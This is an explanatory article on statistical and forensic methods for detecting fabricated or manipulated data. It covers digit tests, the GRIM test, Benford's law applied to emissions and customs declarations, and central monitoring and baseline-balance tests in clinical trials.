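# Statistical and forensic detection of fabricated or manipulated test data

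## How invented or altered test data differ from measured data

Statistical and forensic methods are used to check whether a submitted result comes from real measurements. They are needed because regulators, courts and journals seldom do the measuring themselves. Factories report their own emissions, drug companies pay for the trials of their own drugs, police laboratories identify seized substances for the courts, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) run many of the safety tests on their own models. Some people who report results invent them, or measure properly and then alter or delete the inconvenient ones. Statisticians try to detect this from the numbers alone, by looking for patterns that real measurement would rarely produce. Forensic examiners check the notebooks, instrument files and computer logs behind the numbers.

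### Fabrication, falsification and honest error

Under the US rule for federally funded health research (Office of Research Integrity, 2025), fabrication is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". For example, a nurse might write down a blood pressure for a patient who never turned up. Falsification is manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Recording a measured blood pressure of 148 as 138 is falsification.

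Selective reporting is harder to classify. If a laboratory runs a test five times and submits only the one pass, it has omitted four measurements, which the rule counts as falsification if the remaining record gives a false picture. But researchers constantly make smaller choices, such as which outliers to drop or which outcome to analyse, and some steer those choices towards a publishable result, a practice psychologists call p-hacking. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025), a review of detection methods in psychology, distinguishes p-hacking from fabrication because a p-hacker still works with real data.

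Without the raw data, meaning the first record of a measurement before anyone selects, corrects or summarises it, an outsider has little chance of telling whether a researcher invented data or only left some out. According to Crone and Green, Dirk Smeesters, a social psychologist at Erasmus University, admitted leaving out data to make results significant and described such "data massaging" as common in his field. When the university's committee wanted to check whether he had also invented data, he said the data had been lost when a home computer failed.

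The federal rule on research misconduct excludes honest error and differences of opinion. A finding of misconduct requires evidence that someone more likely than not acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Statistics cannot establish intent, because a column pasted into the wrong place by accident looks the same as one pasted there deliberately.

### What a p-value says about a column of numbers

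Every statistical check compares the submitted data with a null model, a description of what genuine data would look like. One of the simplest null models concerns terminal digits, the last recorded digits of measurements. The Office of Research Integrity's *Check Rightmost Digits for Uniform Distribution* gives the example of a radioactivity count of 5179. A second and third count of the same preparation might give 5118 and 5134. The first two digits repeat because they reflect the quantity being measured, while the last two are noise. Over many such readings, each digit from 0 to 9 should appear in the last place about a tenth of the time. Someone who makes the numbers up has to get the leading digits right and tends to give the last ones little thought.

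In a set of 200 readings, the last digits 0 and 5 might appear 40 times each and the other eight digits 15 times each. The null model, in which all ten digits are equally likely, predicts 20 of each. To calculate chi-square, the usual measure of the misfit, an analyst squares the difference between the observed and expected counts for each digit, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results.

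χ² = 2 × (40 − 20)²/20 + 8 × (15 − 20)²/20 = 40 + 10 = 50

The test has nine degrees of freedom because the total of 200 fixes the tenth count once the other nine are known. If the digits were uniform, chi-square would average 9 and would reach 50 or more in about one in ten million sets of 200 readings. That probability is the p-value, the chance of getting data at least this far from the null model's predictions if the model is true.

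The calculation shows only that uniform digits describe these readings badly. It doesn't put the odds at ten million to one in favour of fraud, because honest habits can have the same effect. Suppose the staff rounded one reading in four to the nearest 5 and read the rest exactly. The 50 rounded readings would give about 25 zeros and 25 fives, and the other 150 would give about 15 of every digit. The expected totals would then be exactly 40 zeros, 40 fives and 15 of each other digit. *Forensic Statistics to detect Data Fabrication*, an entry in The Embassy of Good Science's research-ethics wiki, mistakenly states that if the digits are not uniform, the numbers are false.

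The test flags data for investigation. The share of flags that reflect real fabrication depends partly on how common fabrication is (the base rate), which is not part of the p-value. It also depends on how many tests the examiner ran. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5 percent threshold, will flag an honest data set at least once about 64 percent of the time.

The null model also has to suit the quantity being measured. First digits often follow an uneven pattern known as Benford's law. In *Just post it*, the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn (2012) describes a study co-written by Smeesters in which evenly distributed last digits were the anomaly. Participants said how much they would pay for two T-shirts. People tend to name round prices, and in all the comparable data sets Simonsohn collected, multiples of five made up more than the 20 percent expected from random choice. In the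 suspect study, they made up about 20 percent.

### Repeats, spreads, correlations and impossible means

Numbers with several decimals seldom repeat by chance, so duplicates can be a sign of fabrication. *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) reprints a table with 15 duplicates in its 32 cells. The table comes from a retracted paper co-written by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who fabricated data for 55 of his publications, by Crone and Green's count. Whole lists can also recur. The blog Data Colada discusses a paper in which 49 people in two separate experiments estimated the size of coins, and the sorted estimates from the two experiments were almost the same. Duplicates are weaker evidence on coarse scales. If all answers run from 1 to 7, repeats are inevitable, and the null model has to allow for them.

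Chance also makes the spread of values differ between groups, and people who invent data tend to forget this. Simonsohn's example is an experiment by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues. Participants walked up to a theatre stage, walked down to the orchestra pit, or stayed where they were, and then poured hot sauce for a supposed fellow participant to eat. The average amounts were very different, at about 40, 86 and 66 grams, but the standard deviations, which measure the scatter around each average, were nearly the same, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 grams.

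To test how unusual such similar standard deviations were, Simonsohn ran 100,000 simulations, each drawing three groups of 15 from bell-shaped distributions with the reported averages and one common spread. Assuming a common spread favours the researchers under suspicion, because any true difference in spread would make similar standard deviations less likely. Only 1.3 percent of the simulations gave standard deviations as similar as the reported ones. Simonsohn thought this was far too weak to support a charge as serious as misconduct, so he pooled the paper's three experiments. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers then had standard deviations as similar as those reported. Standard deviations varied much more in other researchers' experiments of the same type. He then obtained the raw data and drew his samples from those instead of from bell curves. The result hardly changed, which ruled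 out some peculiarity of hot-sauce pouring as the explanation.

Falsification can also reduce the variation in data. *Can I trust this paper?* notes that people who alter data to fit a hypothesis tend to remove outliers, which may also leave the reported effect unnaturally large.

Someone who invents data one column at a time must also reproduce the relationships between columns. People who feel ashamed usually feel embarrassed, so ratings of the two should rise and fall together. Data Colada describes data in which they moved in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, while fear and anxiety were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). Checking for this requires some knowledge of the subject, because the null model comes from other people's measurements of the same variables.

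The GRIM test (for "granularity-related inconsistency of means") uses arithmetic rather than probability to check whether a reported mean is possible. Brown and Heathers (2017) explain in *The GRIM test* that a mean of whole numbers can take only certain values. If 25 people each answer with a whole number, the mean must be a multiple of 0.04. A sum of 86 gives 3.44 and a sum of 87 gives 3.48, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible. Only 25 of the 100 two-decimal endings can occur, so a person who made up a plausible mean would fail the test about three times in four. The steps shrink as the group grows, and with 100 or more people every two-decimal mean is possible.

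A failure proves that the paper gives the wrong mean, number of people, or description of the scale, but not which of these is wrong. If six of the 25 people skipped the question and the researcher forgot to mention it, dividing 66 by 19 gives a correct mean of 3.47. Each person's score may also be an average over several questions, in which case it need not be a whole number. According to Crone and Green, when Brown and Heathers applied the test to articles from psychology journals, about half contained at least one impossible mean. Crone and Green attribute such cases mostly to carelessness.

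### Why people invent numbers badly

Simonsohn argues that fabricating data well requires knowing both how the phenomenon behaves, including its typical values, outliers and correlations, and how chance affects a sample of a given size. People have poor intuition about the effects of chance. When they imagine four coin tosses, they almost never imagine four alike, though real coins land that way one time in eight. *Making Sense of Randomness* (Falk and Konold, 1997) reviews experiments in which people try to produce random sequences. They usually alternate too much, and they also judge sequences that alternate too much to be the most random.

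In *Data fabrication*, Mosimann, Wiseman and Edelman (1995) asked subjects to invent three-digit lottery numbers, making the digits as random as they could. Many could not produce an even distribution. Across 8,280 digits, the order from most to least popular was 1, 2, 3, 6, 4, 9, 7, 0, 8, 5. Subjects did best in the leftmost place, and success in one place was not associated with success in another. They were trying to make the digits random, whereas someone fabricating laboratory counts usually isn't, at least for the last digits. The digits 0 and 5, which honest rounding makes more common, were among the least popular. An excess or shortage of 0s and 5s may therefore give some indication of whether numbers were rounded or invented, although a fabricator who wanted to imitate rounded readings would presumably write plenty of both.

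People can learn to invent sequences that look more random. In *Can People Behave "Randomly"?* (Neuringer, 1986), students tried to type random sequences of two numbers, and at first every student's sequence differed significantly from chance. After the students received feedback from five or ten statistical measures, those measures could not distinguish their sequences from a computer's.

Fabricators can also use software to generate data. In *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, researchers generated 50 fake tumour samples to go with 100 real ones, using random numbers, resampling of the real data, and imputation (filling gaps with estimated values). Machine learning on digit frequencies separated real from fake with near-perfect accuracy. But such a classifier learns from labelled fakes, which an inspector with a new submission seldom has.

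When fabricated data resemble ordinary research data, checks on spread and correlation have detected them better than digit tests. Hartgerink, Voelkel, Wicherts and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, tested detection methods on 21 arguably genuine data sets from the Stroop task, a classic experiment on naming the ink colour of words, and 28 that participants had made up. Digit analyses did no better than chance, while the performance of checks on variances, effect sizes and correlations ranged from fairly good to excellent. Crone and Green add that the invented correlations scattered much more widely than the genuine ones, so a correlation can be suspicious for being too strong as well as too weak. However, Hartgerink and colleagues argue against applying these statistical checks widely or automatically.

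### Three kinds of evidence

A statistical flag proves little on its own, so investigators also use other evidence. In these cases, they combine patterns in the numbers with traces in the records and comparison with an independent copy of the data or a retest.

In one Office of Research Integrity case, a researcher's notebook held radioactivity counts, some with printed tapes from the counter and some without. For the counts without tapes, the radioactive spots had never been cut out of the experimental sheets, so nobody could have put them in the counter. Investigators then found that the last digits were uniformly distributed in the counts with tapes and significantly uneven in the others. The uncut sheets are by far the stronger evidence. But comparing digits within one notebook is better than testing the suspect digits alone, because the genuine counts serve as the null model and a general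 habit of rounding would have shown up in both sets.

Missing records can also be evidence of misconduct. The federal rule treats them as such when a researcher knowingly destroys the relevant records after hearing of an allegation. *Can I trust this paper?* recounts how the journal editor T. Miyakawa asked for the data behind 41 papers with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21 at once, and another 19 were rejected because the data were insufficient or did not match the reported results. Some of those authors may simply have kept poor records. When Simonsohn asked colleagues for raw data, the most common answer was that they no longer had them, for reasons ranging from stolen laptops to corrupted spreadsheets.

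Reviewers of clinical trials already check much more than the numbers. In *Trustworthiness assessment of published clinical trials*, Alfirevic and Weeks (2024) reduced 41 publications on the subject to 77 questions, only 14 of which are statistical. The others cover matters such as registration, ethics approval, copied text and whether the reported events could have happened.

Independent copies and retests both require someone outside the submitter's control. An independent copy is a copy of the records held by such a person, so later edits show up as differences between the two files. In a retest, another party measures the same sample or runs the same model again. Either method can expose a forgery that passes every statistical check, because neither depends on the forger making mistakes.

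Simonsohn ran something close to a retest of the T-shirt study. Although the two designs were very similar, people in the suspect data who offered more for one tended to offer less for the other, with a correlation of −0.67. When he showed the same pictures to new participants, the correlation was +0.80. A small difference could have come from the change of participants, but a difference of almost 1.5 is hard to explain that way.

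## Screening self-reported figures with Benford's law

Regulators receive far more self-reported figures than they can check by measuring again, so they need a cheap way to pick out the ones worth checking. One method is to count first digits. Terminal digits are often close to uniform in honest data, but first digits usually aren't, and in many collections of numbers far more values begin with 1 than with 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in 1881 and the physicist Frank Benford rediscovered it in 1938, as Hyman (2026), in *Why Eight Percent of Benford Sequences Never Converge*, recounts. Under Benford's law, the probability that a number begins with the digit d is

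P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which gives these frequencies:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent of values | 30.1 | 17.6 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

### Which numbers follow the law

Suppose a plant emits 100 pounds of a chemical and its emissions grow by 10 percent a year. The figure begins with 1 for more than seven years, until emissions reach 200 pounds. It begins with 9 for only about 13 months, as emissions grow from 900 to 1,000 pounds. On a logarithmic scale, the stretch from 1 to 2 makes up 30.1 percent of the distance from 1 to 10, and the stretch from 10 to 20 makes up the same share of the distance from 10 to 100. Values that spread smoothly over several factors of ten therefore begin with 1 about 30 percent of the time. The choice of units makes no difference, because converting pounds to kilograms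 moves every value the same distance along the scale.

Numbers confined to a narrow range can't be expected to follow Benford's law. Nearly all adults are between 100 and 200 centimetres tall, so nearly all their heights in centimetres begin with 1. Telephone numbers and postcodes can't be expected to follow it either, because their first digits depend on whoever drew up the numbering plan.

Even Benford's own data sets vary in how well they fit his law. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, applied seven measures of fit to the 20 data sets in Benford's 1938 paper. Five of the sets, including river areas and numbers from newspapers, agreed with the law on every measure. Atomic weights missed it by a wide margin, though nobody had tampered with them. They run from 1 for hydrogen to 238 for uranium, but more than half are above 100 and so begin with 1 or 2, which means they aren't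 spread evenly enough for the law to apply.

### Toxic emissions that firms report themselves

The best-known regulatory use of Benford's law is on data from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Manufacturing plants that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report how much of it they release. According to EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2013* (2015), facilities work out these quantities from "readily-available data", so a reported figure may be an estimate.

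Reported releases fell by about 40 percent between 1988 and 1999 (Currie and Schmieder, 2008, *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*). In the first five years of the programme, EPA carried out more than 3,200 inspections and fined 683 facilities for failing to report. A plant that filed a report but understated its releases ran much less risk of a fine.

To find out whether the falls were real, Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, matched readings from more than 5,000 EPA air monitoring stations with the reported emissions of 12 chemicals from plants within 50 kilometres. Concentrations in the air did not always drop as much as the large falls in reported emissions implied. This comparison is only suggestive, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report.

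Marchi and Hamilton then examined the first digits of the monitor readings, since they did not assume that every chemical should follow Benford's law. If a chemical's measured concentrations most often began with low digits, with a steady decline in frequency towards 9, they expected a similar decline in the reported emissions. Of the 12 chemicals, only lead and nitric acid had reported figures that stood out for not following the expected pattern. They concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated substances.

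Using the monitors in this way makes the result stronger than that of a digit test alone, because it gives some assurance that the null model suits the chemical. But the digits don't indicate whether the reports were too low or too high. Currie and Schmieder describe the study as having found underreporting, which would have to come from the comparison of amounts. The digits also can't distinguish deliberate understatement from crude estimation, because first digits could also depart from Benford's law if many plants rounded heavily or used the same rough formula.

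Other checks on the inventory gave mixed results. Currie and Schmieder cite an audit by Natan and Miller (1998) of plants whose reported releases had changed a lot in the early years. Changes in operations and production levels explained over 90 percent of the reductions, so most of them were probably genuine. Currie and Schmieder also cite Koehler and Spengler (2007), who found systematic underreporting in the aluminium industry.

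Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) later applied Benford's law to the lead figures in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*. They found that reports became significantly more accurate after EPA introduced a new lead rule in 2001. This surprised them because firms had to cut emissions more, while the chance of an audit and the expected penalties had apparently fallen. They attributed the improvement to firms' investment in better reporting to meet the rule's requirements and to greater public awareness of the dangers of lead.

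A digit test also has trouble distinguishing more careful reporting from a change in which plants report. The rule lowered the reporting threshold for lead from 10,000 pounds, or 25,000 for some facilities, to 100 pounds, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Environmental Defense Praises EPA's Lead Reporting Standards*, which brought in much smaller users of lead. A wider range of plants tends to produce a wider range of emissions, which could move the first digits closer to Benford's law even if no plant had become more careful. Comparing only plants that reported both before and after the change would avoid the problem.

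### Traders who know about the test

Importers in the European Union pay duty on the value they declare, so dishonest traders have a reason to declare less. Customs services can't easily train software on past frauds, because they investigate only a small minority of declarations and final court judgments can arrive long after fraudsters have changed their methods. A digit test doesn't require past cases, and because it analyzes all of a trader's declarations together, it can detect repeated misconduct even when no single value looks odd.

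In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) studied this approach with data from a customs service. They expect the law to hold for honest traders who make many declarations and deal in many goods, since values drawn from many distributions tend towards it. As a rule of thumb, the number of different goods should be at least a fifth of the number of declarations.

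A trader who has heard of Benford's law can choose first digits in the right proportions, such as 30.1 percent ones, and fill in the remaining digits some other way. The usual chi-square test on first digits can't detect this.

Benford's law also applies to the digits after the first. Scaling a declared value of 4,720 euros to 4.72 and removing the first digit, for example, leaves a remainder of 0.72. Under the law, about 54.7 percent of remainders are below one half, whereas a trader who picks the later digits evenly at random gets 50 percent. The remainder also depends slightly on the first digit. It is below one half for 58.5 percent of values beginning with 1, but for only 51.3 percent of those beginning with 9. Someone who took the first digits from one honest list and the later digits from another would remove this correlation, but it is so weak (0.056) that its absence would be hard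 to detect.

One of the new tests compares all of a trader's remainders with the distribution that the law predicts. Another groups values by first digit and compares their sums. If an analyst scales all the values in Benford data to between 1 and 10 and adds up those that begin with each digit, the nine totals should be about equal. The test subtracts the ordinary first-digit chi-square from a measure of how unequal the totals are, which leaves mostly information about the later digits. Barabesi and colleagues combine the two tests by taking the smaller p-value and correcting for the choice.

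Barabesi and colleagues simulated traders with 500 declarations each, setting every test to flag 1 percent of honest traders. When the manipulated values had Benford first digits and evenly distributed later digits, the first-digit test flagged about 1 percent of the manipulators, the same rate as for honest traders. The combined test flagged about 55 percent. With other ways of filling in the later digits, its detection rate ranged from 8 percent to almost 100 percent, and was lowest when the invented digits were already close to those of real Benford data. A trader who generated every digit from the law would escape detection, because the figures would match the null model. They consider this less likely in practice, partly because legal and administrative constraints limit what a trader can write on a declaration.

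Rounding can also produce false positives. When the researchers cut every honest value to two significant digits, the combined test flagged every simulated trader. With four or more digits, the false positive rate stayed near 1 percent. They therefore compare real traders' declarations with simulated honest values cut to the same numbers of digits.

Real declarations from two suspicious traders show how the tests work. Operator A had 290 distinct values whose first digits fitted Benford's law well (p about 0.6), but the test based on the nine totals gave a p-value below 0.0001. Operator B had 2,298 distinct values, and again the first digits fitted (p = 0.58) while the combined test gave 0.004. But Operator B had only about a twentieth as many goods as values, so there was little reason to expect the law to hold. Barabesi and colleagues therefore find the close fit of the first digits puzzling.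 It might mean that someone chose them to fit. But the evidence from the later digits is also weaker, because an honest trader in so few goods might depart from the law there too.

Barabesi and colleagues don't claim that either trader committed fraud. They write that lawful but unforeseen economic factors might affect the digits, and they leave verifying any manipulation to the authorities. Later digits can show unusual patterns even in pure mathematics. The first digits of the powers of 7 follow Benford's law, but Hyman found that the first and third digits were still strongly related after 40,000 terms. For the powers of most of the whole numbers he tested, the relationship soon faded.

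### How far from the law is too far?

Real data never follow Benford's law perfectly, and a large enough sample will make any departure statistically significant. Suppose a fraction f of n values has evenly distributed first digits and the rest follow the law. Leaving out a small term, the average first-digit chi-square is then

χ² ≈ 8 + 0.4 × n × f²

The chi-square statistic for first digits averages 8 for honest data that follow Benford's law, and the usual 5 percent significance threshold is 15.5. If 5 percent of the values are contaminated in this way, the expected statistic is about 9 for 1,000 values, which is too close to 8 to stand out. For 100,000 values it is about 108, although the share of contaminated values is the same.

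Cano-Rodríguez proposes reversing this calculation. An analyst takes the observed chi-square and asks what fraction of a perfect Benford sample of the same size would have to be replaced to produce it on average. This fraction is the equivalent contamination proportion. For 5,000 values with a chi-square of 18, it is about 7 percent, so the departure is small even though it is statistically significant. For 100 values with a chi-square of 14, it is 34.6 percent, even though the result is not significant.

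The proportion can also be calculated for other measures of fit, which exposes some arbitrary classifications. Auditors often use fixed cutoffs for the average gap between observed and expected frequencies. Cano-Rodríguez re-examined a study of trading in non-fungible tokens (digital collectibles) that had used such cutoffs. The study had labeled one data set with an equivalent contamination of 8.21 percent "close conformity" and another at 8.59 percent nonconforming.

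A high proportion doesn't mean that someone invented that share of the figures. The estimate assumes that contaminated values have evenly distributed first digits, and it can be high by chance in small samples. About 8 percent of sets of 100 genuine values would have a chi-square of 14 or more, which corresponds to an equivalent contamination of at least a third. Cano-Rodríguez therefore recommends it as a supplement to significance tests, whose p-values show how easily chance alone could produce a deviation that large.

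The measure is perhaps most useful when its result is implausible, which can indicate that Benford's law does not suit the data. Eutsler and colleagues (2023) found that COVID-19 death counts departed further from the law in Republican-leaning US counties than in Democratic-leaning ones, and suggested that politics had affected reporting. When Cano-Rodríguez converted their results, the equivalent contamination was 100 percent for the Republican-leaning counties and 77 to 87 percent for the Democratic-leaning ones, which would mean that officials had invented most or all of the figures in both groups. It is much more plausible that county death counts never followed the law, because they are mostly small numbers in a narrow range. Republican-leaning counties also tend to have fewer people, which could explain why their counts fitted worse.

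### Measuring misstatement or choosing whom to audit

Accounting researchers have used how far a company's figures depart from Benford's law to measure how inaccurate its accounts are. Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015) popularised this measure. They found no significant departure in 86 percent of the annual statements they tested and concluded that most statements conform to the law. But the average statement contained only 125 figures, and with so few, a test can easily miss a large departure. Cano-Rodríguez calculates an average equivalent contamination of about 35 percent.

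This makes it a poor way to detect the usual kinds of accounting fraud. The expected chi-square result would reach the 5 percent threshold only if roughly 44 of the 125 figures were replaced by ones with evenly distributed first digits. A company that wants to look more profitable may need to change only a few, and some changes, such as raising revenue from 6.1 to 6.8 million, leave the first digit the same. Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy*.

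People who use the law for screening can reply that they don't need it to measure misstatement. Barabesi and colleagues use their tests only to identify traders who deserve more substantial checks, and suggest comparing the results with those of other methods, such as tests for unusual prices. This more modest use is easier to defend, but it still requires evidence that inspectors find more fraud among flagged traders than among traders picked at random. Two examples can't provide that evidence. A customs service would have to inspect some traders who passed the test as well as those who failed, and compare what it found.

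## Finding fabricated patients in clinical trials

In a randomised clinical trial, analysts can use random assignment as the null model. Because chance decides which patients get which treatment, the groups should differ in age, weight or blood pressure before treatment starts only as much as chance allows. Analysts can check this without assuming that the data follow a general pattern such as Benford's law.

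### Groups that chance could not have formed

In *Are these data real?* (2005), Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues used this fact to examine a trial that referees for the medical journal *BMJ* had doubted. The trial tested a diet rich in fruit and vegetables on 831 patients with coronary heart disease or risk factors for it, and its p-values did not fit the averages and standard deviations reported with them. When the journal asked for the original data, the first author sent handwritten sheets. The statisticians compared the trial's data with data on 838 patients from a large trial of blood-pressure drugs that had raised no concerns. They used only baseline measurements, taken before treatment, because a diet or drug that works will make the groups differ later.

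In the diet trial, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) differed significantly between the two groups for 16 of 22 variables, and the averages differed significantly for 10. At a 5 percent threshold, chance would produce about one significant difference in each set of 22. The average height was about 165 centimetres in both groups, but the standard deviation was 6.9 centimetres in one and 3.9 in the other, a difference with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. The drug trial had only five variables to compare. None differed significantly in average or variance, whereas four of the same five had significantly different variances in the diet trial.

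The last digits supported the same conclusion. In the drug trial, staff strongly favoured certain digits when they measured height, but their preferences were similar for both groups (p = 0.83), as expected if patients were assigned at random. In the diet trial, the pattern of last digits differed significantly between the groups for 14 variables. Some digits were also far too common in the laboratory measurements of cholesterol, which people don't usually estimate by eye.

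Al-Marzouki and colleagues concluded that someone had fabricated or falsified the data, after considering two other explanations. The first was that the patients were real but someone had steered them into one group or the other. That should have produced different averages for things a doctor could see at recruitment, such as weight or blood pressure, but the averages were similar. Steering was also unlikely to make heights more variable in one group without changing the average. The second was that a different person kept the records for each group, although the trial's paper claimed that the staff who recorded the data didn't know which group each patient was in. Different recording habits could explain the digits, but they would hardly change the averages and variances.

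Given these numbers, the groups almost certainly did not come from the randomisation that the paper described. Concluding that the data were fabricated also assumes that no innocent explanation has been missed, and an official investigation could have tested that conclusion. *Suspected research fraud* (White, 2005) explains that editors found this so hard because the researcher worked outside the jurisdiction of any official research body. An informal international inquiry into his work had already gone on for more than a decade.

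### Comparing each hospital with the others

Comparing treatment groups can miss fabrication at a single hospital in a large trial, especially if someone invents data in the same way for both groups. Drug companies and other trial sponsors have traditionally sent monitors to each hospital to compare the trial's forms with the patients' medical records. According to *A statistical approach to central monitoring of data quality in clinical trials* (Venet, Doffagne and colleagues, 2012), these visits can take up to 30 percent of a large trial's budget, and the monitors may miss errors that are already in the medical records. The paper proposes central statistical monitoring, which means searching the trial's central database for hospitals with unusual data.

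All the centres in a trial follow the same protocol and fill in the same forms, so their data should be similar apart from chance and real differences between local patients. The software compares each centre with all the others on every variable. A shifted average may come from a badly calibrated instrument. An unusually small variance may mean that someone invented the values or filled gaps with plausible ones. Other tests check digits, missing values, correlations between variables, and dates, since many Sunday visits would be strange for a clinic that closes at weekends. The p-values from all the tests form a table with a row for every centre and a column for every test.

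With hundreds of tests, every centre will have some small p-values by chance. The software therefore averages each centre's p-values on a logarithmic scale, so that 0.1 and 0.001 average to 0.01, and gives less weight to tests that largely repeat one another. It then uses resampling to find how unusual that average is, which gives one p-value for the whole centre. The centre's score is

score = −log₁₀(p)

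A score of 1.3 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and a score of 4 to a p-value of 0.0001.

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried the method on a trial with a known fraud. The Second European Stroke Prevention Study tested aspirin and another drug, dipyridamole, on 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995. One centre had enrolled 438 patients, most of them real people with the right illness who never received the trial drugs. Inconsistent forms had aroused suspicion, but intensive monitoring and an outside audit failed to settle the matter. Blood samples did. The drug concentrations didn't fit the prescribed doses, and the proteins in the samples showed that every one was a mixture of blood from a few people. A court eventually convicted the investigator.

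Five of the seven authors worked for CluePoints, which makes the software, but the analyst who received the database in 2020 did not know which centre had committed the fraud, what kind of fraud it was or how extensive it was. After 838 tests on each centre, five centres had scores above 1.3.

| Centre | Patients | Score | Main reasons for the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.00 | Older patients with more illness and more severe bleeding |
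| B (known fraud) | 438 | 4.14 | No minor side effects reported; very little variation in laboratory results and vital signs |
| C | 15 | 1.55 | Odd vital signs and laboratory results; two fatal strokes |
| D | 137 | 1.51 | More disability at the start; patients often took the drugs incorrectly |
| E | 143 | 1.46 | More illness at the start; 72 patients dropped out |

The fraudulent centre, B, had the second-highest score. An inspector following the ranking would have gone first to centre A, whose unusual results de Viron and colleagues attributed entirely to its older and sicker patients. The other three scores were only just above the threshold, and with 60 centres and a 5 percent threshold, about three honest centres should exceed it by chance. The score alone therefore couldn't separate fraud from an unusual clinic, and the reasons for a high score were more useful. Sick patients produce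 abnormal and scattered results, whereas centre B's patients had pulses and blood pressures that hardly varied, took their pills almost perfectly and never reported a minor complaint.

The analysts then repeated the analysis on the data available at earlier and earlier dates. Centre B first crossed the threshold in May 1991, when it had produced about a quarter of its eventual data. In the real trial, the organisers began a detailed statistical assessment of the centre in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud from the blood samples a year later. The software might have saved the organisers a year or more, though this estimate is probably optimistic because the centre ranked only fourth in May 1991, with a p-value of 0.018, and the analysts used cleaned data. In a running trial, ordinary errors could have hidden some of the signs.

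*A computationally simple central monitoring procedure, effectively applied to empirical trial data*, by a university group (van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues), presents a simpler method that detected the same centre from baseline data alone. The review *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* reports that the method's median false positive rate stayed below 10 percent in every scenario the group tried. These results support the general approach, but both groups tested it on the same fraud, which was unusually large.

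The method also needs enough honest centres to compare with. de Viron and colleagues recommend at least five, and warn that it may miss a problem that affects more than a fifth of the data. Mo, Arora and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) that in 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration signed a three-year agreement with CluePoints to develop algorithms for overseeing trials. They point out that this kind of monitoring can't help with a single-centre trial.

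### Too much or too little balance

Most readers of a published trial get a table with the average and standard deviation of each baseline variable in each group, but they can't compare centres or look at individual patients. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, devised a way to test whether chance could have produced such a table. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) sets out his method step by step.

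For each variable, the analyst uses the averages, standard deviations and group sizes to calculate a p-value for the difference between the groups. Rounding in the published figures makes this imprecise, so the analyst calculates it in two or three ways and keeps the result closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious. The next step is to convert the p-values of all k variables into z-scores, or positions on a bell curve, and combine them:

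Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

Converting Z back gives one p-value for the trial. Across many properly randomised trials, these combined p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster at one end means that the groups within trials are too different, as in the diet trial, while a cluster at the other end means that they are too alike, as they may be when someone has invented the data for both groups.

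Suppose a trial reports seven variables, and the groups match so closely on each one that only 10 percent of random allocations would produce a closer match. Each match is unremarkable on its own, with a z-score of 1.28. Combining the seven scores gives a Z of 7 × 1.28/√7, or about 3.4, and chance would produce an overall match this close in only about one trial in 3,000.

This calculation assumes that the variables are independent, but in real patients they seldom are. Heavier people tend to have higher blood pressure, so an allocation that balances weight will tend to balance blood pressure too. If the seven z-scores had a correlation of 0.4 with one another, about one honest trial in 30 would have groups that match as closely as the groups in this one. Published tables don't give the correlations. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, conclude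 that without them it is extremely difficult to prove that a table is inconsistent with chance.

Carlisle's early successes came from applying the test to many trials by the same people, where a run of improbable tables is harder to attribute to chance. In 2012 he reported that the baseline data in one researcher's trials were very unlikely to have come from proper randomisation. The investigation that followed led to the retraction of 172 papers. Journals also retracted papers by the Schietroma group after the test exposed problems in them, according to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Carlisle Method highlights new spate of data inaccuracies in medical trials*. The World Health Organization had relied on those papers for its advice on giving patients extra oxygen around the time of surgery, which it has since revised.

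An extremely small p-value in a single trial can have an innocent cause. The nutrition trial PREDIMED had one below 10⁻²¹. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the trial's paper, and its authors then republished a corrected version. Carlisle, however, counts PREDIMED as the only one of his earlier discoveries in which the false data did not come from deceit.

Klang and Olsson applied the test to 568 trials from all fields of medicine, taken in the order a database had indexed them. By chance alone, 10 percent should have had combined p-values in the outermost 5 percent at either end. Instead, 26.2 percent (149 trials) did, and trials whose groups were too different outnumbered those whose groups were too alike by more than two to one. Confusing the standard deviation with the standard error, a common mistake, could explain 32 of the 149. The standard error is ten times smaller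 in a group of 100 patients, so reporting it as the standard deviation makes ordinary differences between groups look enormous.

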